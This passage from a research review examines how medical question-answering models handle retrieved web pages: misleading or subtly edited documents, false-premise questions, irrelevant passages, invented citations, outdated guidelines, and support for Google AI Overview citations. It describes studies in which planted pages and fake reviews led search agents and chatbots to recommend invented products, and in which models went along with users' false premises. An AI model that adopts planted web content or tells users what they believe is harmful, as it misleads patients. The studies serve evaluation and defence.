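| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The break-even formula gives 29% for GPT-4.1 mini, close to the Waterloo figure for GPT-5, and 61% for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with a correct page than with none, so search could not help that model at all. The pages averaged more than 2,300 words, which may have been too long for such a small model.

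In this test, GPT-4o was right 13 percentage points more often when the correct page came first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence in seven models. In the Waterloo pairs, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. The direction seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so it is risky for a developer to rely on putting the most trustworthy page first or last without testing it.

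### How the question is worded

Amirshahi and colleagues asked every question in three ways. For the eczema question, the wordings were:

- Neutral: "Can dupixent treat eczema?"
- Consistent with the evidence: the user reports a doctor's advice that Dupixent can treat eczema, and asks how the drug works.
- Inconsistent with the evidence: "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?"

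For treatments that don't work, they swapped the last two templates, so the doctor's advice became the false premise. The table gives GPT-4.1's results on the 2021 questions.

| Wording | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 92.5% | 97.4% | 50.9% |
| Neutral | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| Inconsistent | 66.7% | 93.0% | 32.6% |

A false premise in the question lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 22 percentage points when it had no document, but by only 5 when it had a helpful page. With a helpful page, GPT-5's accuracy was 98.7% for both neutral and inconsistent wording. A helpful page can therefore correct a patient's mistaken belief, which is one of the strongest arguments for search. With a harmful page, a false premise lowered accuracy slightly further, and a true premise helped only partly.

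Amirshahi and colleagues report that consistent wording always gave the best results and inconsistent wording the worst, but their tables are less regular. Without documents, GPT-4.1 did equally well with consistent and inconsistent wording on the COVID-19 questions, and slightly worse with neutral wording. With only 22 questions, differences of that size mean little. The templates also mix two influences, since one includes a doctor's authority and the other an invitation to agree.

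Models also go along with users in other medical tasks. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that language models do not reliably resist illogical requests, including requests to write medical misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw. In a live system, a question with a false premise can mislead the model directly and can also affect the search, which may return pages that support the premise. The Waterloo tests could not measure this second effect because they fixed the documents in advance.

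### Small errors in documents that are mostly right

The harmful pages in these experiments argue for a wrong answer to the user's question. *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines less obvious errors. Its benchmark, MedRGB, uses 3,480 questions from four sets, two based on medical exams (MedQA and MMLU) and two on biomedical research (BioASQ and PubMedQA).

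The first test gave accurate documents to seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B and two models with medical training, Meditron 70B and PMC-Llama 13B. Even accurate documents could lower a strong model's score. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the MedQA questions correctly without documents, but 84.6% with five documents from a Google search. GPT-3.5's score on BioASQ rose from 77.7% to 87.2% with documents.

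For the misinformation test, Ngo and colleagues had GPT-4o write a side question for each document and then edit the document slightly so that it supported a wrong answer to that question. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B a mixture of edited and unedited documents and warned them that some might contain factual errors. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini answered the main question correctly when given five documents.

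| Question set | All five edited | All five accurate |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 70.6% | 85.3% |
| PubMedQA | 40.8% | 59.4% |
| MedQA | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| MMLU | 80.4% | 81.4% |

The errors lowered accuracy considerably on the research questions but barely on the exam questions. The documents probably mattered more for the research questions, which depend on the findings of particular papers. In the exam sets, an error on a side question often leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

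The models seldom detected the edits, despite the warning. When all five documents were false, GPT-4o mini identified 10% to 14% of them as false, depending on the question set, and Llama 3 70B identified 8% to 14%. Llama classified more than 99% of accurate documents correctly, because it rated almost everything as accurate. GPT-3.5 caught the most false documents, up to 29%, but gave the fewest correct answers.

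Irrelevant documents caused a different failure. When none of the five documents was relevant to the question, GPT-4o mini chose "insufficient information" for 90% of the BioASQ questions, though it could answer 83% of them with no documents.

### Do newer models resist better?

GPT-5, the newest model in the Waterloo experiment, appeared only in the single-document test. More recent studies use different questions and documents, but the main result has held up. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about health, psychology and economics. The study kept 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each, a language model wrote a document that argued for a plausible wrong answer.

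In a multiple-choice test, most responses across five models gave the misleading document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the right answer more often than the others. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and those responses were much more likely to be right. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who saw only the answer might get no warning.

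Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document. The models pointed out the conflict in almost every case when the document was implausible, but in only about a quarter of cases when it was highly plausible. This suggests that models are most likely to let a misleading wellness page through without comment when it is calm and well written.

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted pages praising invented brands and tested ten agents that could run several searches and open pages before recommending a product. Agents that kept searching endorsed the fake brands less often than models that received all the pages at once, but they were not better at recognising false evidence. The agents recognised less of it when the planted pages included ratings, certificates and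 user reviews that seemed to support the claim. A prompt that urged caution led to more checking, but the checking rarely made an agent drop a fake brand it had already adopted.

Bi and colleagues describe a televised investigation from March 2026 whose makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations for smart health bracelets. The investigation was about shopping, but the same weakness can affect health products.

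### Why a model follows a page against its own knowledge

Models repeat misleading pages partly because developers instruct them to work from the retrieved documents, which are supposed to be newer and more reliable than their training data. In their test, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues prompted the model to answer from the page it received, so a model that repeated a false page was following instructions.

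*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the choice as a weighted sum. For each possible answer,

score = λ × support from training + (1 − λ) × support from the documents

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. The weight λ is a way of describing the model's behaviour, not a setting that a developer can adjust. Suppose that training gives "yes, Dupixent treats eczema" a support of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the wellness page gives "yes" 0.05 and "no" 0.95. If λ is 0.5, "no" wins by 0.575 to 0.425. The answer changes to "yes" only when λ is above 0.6. Nothing in the sum measures whether the page is true. A fluent page that takes a clear position gets high support, which fits the damage done by the Liar documents.

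In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about treatments and reports of the clinical trials that answer them. In both, they replaced the treatment's name with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. One version presented trial results for using a ladder to help patients start HIV treatment. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the same conclusions as they had from the real trials. They chose "uncertain" more often without the trial reports, so they had some of the relevant knowledge. Even when the prompt asked for scepticism, the swap raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Larger models, reasoning models and a model with medical training were no more sensitive to the swap.

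The question encouraged this by asking what "these studies" found. Reporting a trial accurately is useful, and Mo and colleagues accept that models should normally keep to the documents they receive. But they are concerned that the models seldom added a warning, even for results that any doctor would question.

### When should it follow the page?

Ignoring pages would be a mistake too. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues gave models a correct page for questions the models had answered wrong on their own. Llama 3.1 8B still answered wrong 66.5% of the time, and Meditron3-8B 38.3%. A model that relied only on its training would also miss any safety warning issued after that training.

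A sensible rule is to follow the page when it is more likely to be right than the model. Suppose the model alone is right with probability a, and pages of this kind are right with probability b. If the two disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, then

chance that the page is right = b(1 − a) ÷ [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of the 2021 questions correctly without documents. If 85% of the web pages that answer a question are right, the middle of the range that Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found, the formula gives a page that disagrees with GPT-4.1 a 41% chance of being right, so the model should usually keep its own answer. Against GPT-5, which answered 81.6% correctly, the page's chance is 56%. An official source that is right 99% of the time has a 93% chance even against GPT-4.1. For a new drug on which the model can only guess, a is 0.5 and the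 page's chance equals b, which is 85% for an ordinary page.

The model should therefore treat the same false claim about Dupixent differently depending on who published it and how well the model knows the subject. If a relevance filter passes on a passage's text without its publisher or date, the model lacks much of what it needs to make that judgement.

When the chances are close, as they are for GPT-5, a yes-or-no answer hides the disagreement from the patient. The model can instead report both positions and make clear which one comes from the page. Luo and colleagues also scored this behaviour and found that models were less clear about which statements came from the document when it was written more formally.

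## What happens when the needed evidence is missing or mixed with irrelevant text?

A search can make an answer worse even when it returns only accurate pages. If the pages lack the facts a patient needs, the model tends to omit some facts it would have given without a search, and it often cites pages that do little to answer the question. To find where these problems arise, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check the passages a search returned, the passages the models cited and the finished answers. A revised version of the study with newer models followed in December 2026.

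### How the experts checked each stage

The test used 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each answered every question twice, once without a search and once when given the 16 highest-ranked passages. The search used MedCPT, the embedding model trained on PubMed clicks, because it was the most common choice in the 29 published medical systems the researchers reviewed.

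The unit of measurement was the must-have statement, a single fact that a complete answer has to contain. If a 33-year-old woman asks what might be causing pain in her lower right abdomen, each likely cause, such as appendicitis or ectopic pregnancy, is a must-have statement. The doctors' answers to the patients' questions were already divided into these statements. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from the published explanations. There were 1,925 statements in all, about ten per question.

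The experts made 80,502 judgements. They compared every must-have statement with each of the 16 passages for its question, traced each reference in an answer back to the passages, marked each statement in the answers as true or false, and checked whether each answer contained each must-have statement. Two experts independently labelled a sample, and Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa. It was 0.76 for the relevance of passages and 0.74 for completeness, but only 0.51 for whether a statement was true, so the results on truth are the least certain. Each expert graded all four answers to a question, so a strict grader was equally strict with both methods.

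The experts counted a passage as relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement, which is a stricter standard than most search evaluations use. In one example from their training, a passage advising people with diabetes to limit sweets to once or twice a week did not support the statement that they should avoid sweets. Some of the passages that failed were accurate and on the right subject but contained none of the needed facts.

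### A medical library instead of the web

The passages came from a fixed collection rather than the open web. It held 23.9 million PubMed articles, about 9,300 peer-reviewed StatPearls articles for clinicians, 18 medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and all of Wikipedia. It had no shops, wellness sites or forums, so the experiment mostly leaves out the harm from false pages and shows what happens when pages are reliable but unhelpful.

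Searching the open web adds misleading pages to the problems described here. But the web also has many more pages written for patients, and a commercial search engine probably handles everyday wording better than MedCPT, which was trained on searches for research papers. In the tests by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, at least half of the results from ordinary search engines gave the right answer. Their measure differs from the one in this experiment, but the result is a good reason not to assume that Google or Bing would do as badly as the search used here.

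### Most of the passages did not help

The experts judged 21.7% of the passages relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16 for an average question. The share was 28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam questions, which also include details of the patient's history and symptoms. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the exam questions, so a system that kept only that passage would usually have given the model nothing useful.

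Together, the 16 passages covered only about 33% of the must-have facts. The model had to supply the rest from its training.

Changing the search method didn't solve this. The researchers also tried BM25 keyword search and a newer embedding model from Alibaba, but none of the three methods was best on all five sets of exam questions in the comparison.

Missing evidence is more likely when the patient doesn't yet have a diagnosis. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google gave Gemini 3.8 Flash a catalogue of 354 titles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, and let it choose up to five for each case. Its choices included the right title for 97.3% of the cases about treatment, where the condition was usually known, but for only 56.1% of the cases that asked for possible diagnoses.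 Someone who asks about Dupixent and eczema has already named the drug and the condition to search for, which someone with an unexplained rash can't do.

### What the models cited

The table shows the average number of references per answer in the Yale experiment.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages from the search | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant passages from the search | 2.6 | 1.6 |
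| References that the search had not returned | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Total | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Only 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and 43% of those that Llama cited. Picking passages at random would have given 22%, so the models did some filtering, though not much. They also missed many relevant passages, with GPT-4o citing 49% of them and Llama 28%.

The experts checked passages for the must-have facts that a good answer needs, so a passage they counted as irrelevant may still support the minor detail it is cited for. Their count shows whether the model found the important evidence, but not whether each citation supports its sentence.

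The prompt allowed the models to add references of their own. Kim and colleagues searched online for these references and could not find 77.2% of Llama's or 13.3% of GPT-4o's. Many of Llama's references had invented titles, authors or journals. A small model given poor search results can therefore cite sources that don't exist.

The right document can also contain irrelevant text. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave the models the exact BMJ Best Practice entry for each case, either in full or only the section that matched the question. With only the section, every model did better, and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the recommended care in 96.2% of cases. A full entry covers several groups of patients and several lines of treatment, and the researchers think the recommendations for other patients distracted the models.

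### How the answers changed

Without a search, 68% of GPT-4o's answers contained no false statement. With the 16 passages, the share fell to 62%, a drop of 12 questions out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%.

The drop looks smaller when the experts' marks are averaged over individual statements, at 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. This is mostly because each answer contained about 20 statements. If every statement has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 97.6% it is about 62%, so a small rise in the error rate per statement leaves several more answers in every hundred with at least one error.

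GPT-4o's statements were 97.1% accurate when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% accurate when they cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%. GPT-4o probably drew most of these facts from its training and attached a passage to them, while Llama depended more on the passage's content.

One patient's question shows how an error gets from the search into the answer. The patient asked, "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the DC Comics character, and about a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then wrote about the fictional character. Any reasonable relevance filter would have removed those passages.

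The other patient asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at once. GPT-4o answered that 400 mg is the safest dose. Several of the passages were studies that used 400 mg as the standard single dose for adults, some of them to compare how the body absorbs different products. The passages were accurate and about the right drug, so a filter might well have kept them. GPT-4o wrongly treated the dose that researchers had chosen for a trial as advice on what is safest.

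Kim and colleagues describe similar errors. GPT-4o correctly judged a patient's level of the hormone prolactin, 28 ng/mL, to be normal, then called it abnormal after reading a passage with an upper limit of 25 that didn't apply to the case. Both models correctly explained how long flu lasts in one person when they had no passages, but with a search they described the length of the flu season instead.

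### Why a model leaves out facts it knows

Search also made the answers less complete. The share of must-have facts in the answers fell by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.4 for GPT-4o. The first version of the study breaks this share down by what the search had returned.

| Where the fact was | GPT-4o, no search | GPT-4o, search | Llama, no search | Llama, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a passage that the model cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
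| In a passage that the model did not cite | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| In none of the passages | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The bottom row is the best evidence that missing passages cause omissions. The search gave the models nothing on these facts, but Llama left out about one in eight of those it had included without a search. The other two rows are harder to interpret, because a model that leaves out a fact has less reason to cite the passage containing it. That alone would raise the top row's score and lower the middle row's.

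The instructions don't fully explain the omissions, since the prompt said only that the passages "may be used". Experiments outside medicine suggest that including any text in the prompt makes a model rely less on its training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models received a passage along with questions they could answer without it. In more than 60% of cases, the models no longer gave that answer, even when the passage was on an unrelated subject.

 

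The loss can outweigh the gain. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorted questions by whether a model could answer them unaided, then added passages to both groups. The overall effect is

net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown questions) − (share known × loss on known questions)

A model with 7 billion parameters did not know the answers to 81.5% of the questions, and search raised its score on those by 8.0 points. On the 18.5% it did know, search lowered its score by 51.2 points. Overall, this was a gain of 6.5 points and a loss of 9.5, so the score fell by 3.0. When the passages were certain to contain the answer, the score on known questions still fell by 41.6 points, but the overall score rose by 4.2. The real damage is probably smaller than these numbers. The known questions were the ones the model had just answered correctly, so its score on them could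 only fall, and the test required an exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions, suggests two causes for such losses. Training to follow instructions may teach models to put text supplied by the user above their own knowledge, and conflicting or irrelevant passages may make them less certain of what they know. Either would explain why a model given three passages on how Dupixent works might explain how it works but omit the side effects, which it would have listed without the passages. A third possibility is that the model takes the passages as a guide to what the answer should cover.

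Models sometimes respond to useless passages by declining to answer instead. In the tests by Ngo and colleagues, GPT-4o mini mostly replied that it had insufficient information. Patients can at least recognize that reply as a non-answer, but they can't tell from a fluent answer alone that a warning is missing.

### Rewriting the question and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues tried two fixes. One was to have the model write a draft answer with its reasoning, then use the draft as the search query to find better passages. Sohn, the second author, had used a similar method in RAG2. A draft about poison ivy would probably mention a rash and a plant, which should steer the search away from pages about comics.

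For the exam questions in MedQA, the rewritten queries raised the share of relevant passages among the top 256 from 13% to 32%. The researchers' own filter, not the experts, judged relevance, so the exact figures are uncertain. The method also risks searching for evidence about the wrong disease if the draft names the wrong one.

The other fix was a filter, for which the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' labels for 3,200 passages. They tested it by cross-validation, in which the model is always tested on labels held back from its training, and compared it with two models that had only a prompt and no training on the labels.

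| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the labels | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

From an average list of 16 passages, the trained filter would keep about 2.3 of the 3.5 relevant ones and 1.6 of the 12.5 irrelevant ones. The model answering the question would then receive about four passages, most of them relevant, but would miss a third of the relevant ones. GPT-4o would keep fewer than two passages in total. The small model trained on doctors' labels therefore filtered better than the much larger GPT-4o working from a prompt, though its F1 of 0.62 is still modest.

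The first version of the study tested the repairs on sets of up to 500 exam questions. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when the search returned 32 passages.

| Question set | No search | Plain search | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
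| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |

On MedQA, plain search lowered the score, but adding the repairs raised it above the score without search. On MedMCQA, the combined system beat no search by 12 points, the largest gain in the study, but nine of those points came from plain search. On MMLU-Pro, search with the repairs scored slightly lower than plain search. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

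The revised version extends the test to nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, and seven open models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters. All nine did better with the repaired search than with conventional search, but the two strongest, including GPT-5.4, did no better with it than with no search.

Experts also repeated the stage-by-stage check on a small sample of published case reports that Llama 3.1 8B had answered. Even with both repairs, 36.3% of the passages cited were irrelevant, down from 57% for the same model in the original test, although the questions were different.

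### Why stronger models gain less

Much of this follows from the formula for the net change, which subtracts the right answers that search makes wrong from the wrong answers that it corrects. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly without search, and search corrects half of its wrong answers. Accuracy rises by five points. If the passages also lead the model to answer incorrectly one in 18 of the questions it had right, the gain is cancelled. A weaker model has more wrong answers for search to correct and fewer right answers to lose.

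GPT-4o's results fit this. It answered 92.2% of the MedQA questions correctly without a search, and plain search lowered its score whether the model received one passage or 32. Its gains from the repaired search came on the two sets where it had the most room to improve, 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on the very hard MedXpertQA. Kim and colleagues point out that a model may have seen public exam questions in training. Memorised answers would raise its score without a search and hide some of the benefit of searching.

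The same shrinking benefit appears with real web search. Bergamaschi and colleagues generated 3,200 patient cases from BMJ Best Practice and had seven Gemini models propose what to do, with and without Google Search results. Another Gemini model graded the proposals against BMJ Best Practice, and its grades matched those of physicians in 89% of 200 test cases. Search results raised the share of proposals that followed the recommendations by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The best model had already scored 83.1% without them.

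However, strength doesn't fully explain the result, because the smaller Gemini models in that test gained little from the search results even though they had more to learn from them. A model needs some skill to pick out the relevant passages, and a weak one may lack both the knowledge and the skill. The benefit may therefore be largest for models of middling strength, which can use the evidence but don't already know it.

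In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four collections of texts. Across these sizes, search usually changed the score by no more than one or two points, though on multiple-choice questions it lowered the average for Llama 3.1 8B by two to six points. Earlier work, mostly with models such as GPT-3.5, had reported gains of up to 18%.

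They conclude that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence, but they didn't have anyone check whether the passages were relevant. All four search methods may have returned mostly useless text, as MedCPT did in the Yale experiment. The one clear gain is consistent with this, since it came when the models searched PubMed to answer BioASQ questions, which experts had written from PubMed papers. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) likewise found that searching textbooks significantly improved accuracy on MedQA. Search seems to help most when the collection covers what the questions are about, which a patient's search can't guarantee.

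### Questions that still need a search

Exam questions mostly cover settled knowledge, so exam results understate how much search helps with facts that have changed since a model was trained. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected facts that changed after February 16, 2026, including 62 from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered only 24 of 103 open questions about such facts. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which six leading models did consistently badly on questions about newly approved drugs.

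Changed guidelines are harder for a model to handle than new drugs, because it already has an answer that used to be right. For example, the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the withdrawal of the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this as an example of how old training data can lead to unsafe advice, and warns that a model may support the old recommendation with evidence that was valid at the time. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 questions whose answers had changed, and all eight did better on the older knowledge.

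Web search helps more when recommendations have recently changed. In 630 cases that Bergamaschi and colleagues built around such updates, it raised the Gemini models' scores by 4.6 points on average, nearly six times its effect on the ordinary cases. Giving the models the updated entry raised their scores by 15.0 points, so search achieved less than a third of that gain. It sometimes missed the revision or returned older pages alongside it. Every model scored lower with an outdated entry than with no text.

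A model can have the updated guideline and still not follow it fully. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and the text of the updated guideline for each of 1,709 changes. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, but only 77.9% of its answers included the whole change. The other answers left out details such as which patients the new advice applies to, or kept part of the old advice. The grader, another language model, rated 91.6% of the model's answers clinically correct, including more than half of the incomplete ones.

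The correct answer can also depend on where the patient lives. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of cases for which US and international recommendations differ. Without a search, the models scored 11.1 points lower on the international versions than on the US versions. They sometimes used British terms, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, while applying American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points and lowered the US scores by 0.4 points. Giving the models the correct regional entry raised the international scores by 18.9 points.

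A hospital's own rules, such as which antibiotic its doctors should try first, may not be on the web. A model can follow them only if the hospital adds them to a collection that the software searches.

Kim and colleagues suggest that future systems search only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient. This would avoid much of the harm that searching does to answers a strong model already gets right, but it would work poorly when guidelines have changed, because the model may be confident in the old advice. It would be safer to decide by the type of question. The software could always search for questions about a recent drug, a dose, a treatment recommendation or the rules in a particular country, and skip the search for questions such as how eczema develops.

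## Do Google's AI Overviews rest on good health sources that support them?

Google's AI Overviews cite many reputable health sites, but those pages often don't support the statements that link to them. About 43% of cited statements were unsupported in a 2026 audit of health questions, compared with 11% of claims in another 2026 audit that covered searches on all subjects. Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted.

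### The questions behind the two audits

Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University took their questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing chatbots. Each conversation comes with a rubric, a list of things that physicians want an answer to contain or avoid, and each item is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, one item gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 points for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

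The researchers kept 3,611 English-language questions about a health problem. Between September 16 and 18, 2026, they searched Google using the users' exact words and saved the Overview and the first five ordinary results, excluding videos. Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of the questions. The median question had 31 words, much longer than a typical search, and some questions combined several chat messages.

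The second audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), collected 55,393 trending US queries from Google Trends over 40 days in March and April 2026. More than half were about sports and only 278 were about health. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of all queries and 26.6% of health queries, so the audit includes just 74 health Overviews. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries worded as questions, compared with 9.5% of the rest.

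### Which pages the Overviews cite

In the Northwestern audit, the Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results listed below them, even though Overviews with links had eight or nine each. The table shows how often some well-known websites appeared among the Overviews' links and among the ordinary results.

| Website | Share of Overview citations | Share of top five results |
|---|---|---|
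| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| UK National Health Service | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Ubie Health | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The last three are commercial publishers. Together they supplied about 5% of the Overviews' citations and 3.5% of the ordinary results, so the shift towards them is small. The drop for the big hospitals and the NHS is larger, but part of it may arise because a list of eight pages has to draw on a wider range of sites than a list of five.

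Agnoli and colleagues also had software score every page on the JAMA criteria and two items from the HONcode, both checklists for health websites. Ordinary search results did slightly better than the pages cited by AI Overviews on four of the six items. The largest gap was on authority, where 64% of ordinary results and 59% of cited pages passed. On disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest, 35% and 32% passed. The other two gaps were one and two percentage points. The authority item also passes any page from a government or academic institution, so its gap partly double-counts the shift away from hospital and government sites.

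Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this. They scored websites from 0 to 1 on a published scale that combines several ratings of news sites, and the pages that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results. In health, the averages were 0.737 and 0.645. However, half of the first-page links led to social media and other sites with little editorial control, such as Facebook and Reddit, while only 14% of the Overviews' links did. The comparison changes when it covers only the results near the top:

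| Ordinary results compared | Overview citations | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The averages for Overviews vary because each row covers only the queries with scores on both sides of the comparison. In both audits, the Overviews' sources are slightly worse than the top five results, which is the comparison the Northwestern researchers made. They are better than the results further down the page, but few people scroll that far. The scale mostly rates whole sites and covered only 60% of the pages that Overviews cited.

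### Overviews without any sources

Of the 3,481 Overviews in the Northwestern audit, 327 (9.4%) had no links. Agnoli and colleagues grouped the questions by how much harm a poor answer could do. The high-risk group included possible emergencies and questions where an oversimplified answer could omit something crucial. The share of Overviews without links was 6.4% for low-risk questions, 8.1% for medium-risk ones and 17.6% for high-risk ones.

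The length of the questions explains much of this seemingly alarming trend. Questions whose Overviews had no links averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the others. Among single messages of 44 words or fewer, the shares were 4.3%, 6.5% and 7.5%, so the trend remains but is much weaker for the kind of question people usually type into a search box.

### How many cited statements hold up

To measure support, Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point in an Overview as one statement, which gave them 24,060 statements. They could check only about half of these against a cited page:

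| Type of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited, and possible to check | 50.6% |
| Factual, with no citation | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |
| Cited, but with an unreadable page and no support on the readable ones | 10.9% |

An open classifier called HallOumi checked the statements against the cited pages. It processed each page in overlapping passages and estimated the probability that the text supported each sentence of a statement. A statement counted as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were. By this test, the cited pages supported 5,735 of the 12,175 statements, or 47.1%.

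The classifier misses a good deal of real support. In the hand check of 100 statements, two people judged 67 supported, of which HallOumi had recognised 51. Its sensitivity, the share of supported statements that it recognises, was therefore 51 ÷ 67, or 76.1%. It had rejected 30 of the 33 statements that the people judged unsupported, which gives a specificity of 90.9%. With these two rates, one can work back from what the classifier reported to what the true share probably was. The share of statements that it accepts consists of the supported ones it recognises and the unsupported ones it lets through:

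accepted = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that epidemiologists use to correct for errors in screening tests:

true share = (accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 ≈ 0.567

If 56.7 of every 100 cited statements are supported, the classifier correctly accepts 76.1% of those, about 43.2, and wrongly accepts 9.1% of the other 43.3, about 3.9. The total of 47.1 matches the classifier's reported figure.

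The corrected estimate of 56.7% has a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. Before the correction, the interval was 46.1% to 48.2%. It became much wider because the correction depends on a hand check of 100 statements, of which only 33 were unsupported. If the classifier had made six errors on those 33 instead of three, the estimate would have been about 50%. The two people who did the hand check also judged different statements, so it is unknown how often they would have agreed.

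The unreadable pages probably make the result look slightly better than it should, because a statement that cites one is counted if another cited page supports it and excluded if none does. Among all statements except headings and conversational text, about 35% had a supporting citation. That share would be 48% if every unreadable page supported its statement.

### Why the other audit found far fewer unsupported claims

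Xu and colleagues split each Overview into single claims, about 13 on average, and had xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning compare each one with the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, the pages clearly supported 84.6% and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. They did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. The last three groups make up the 11.0% that count as unsupported.

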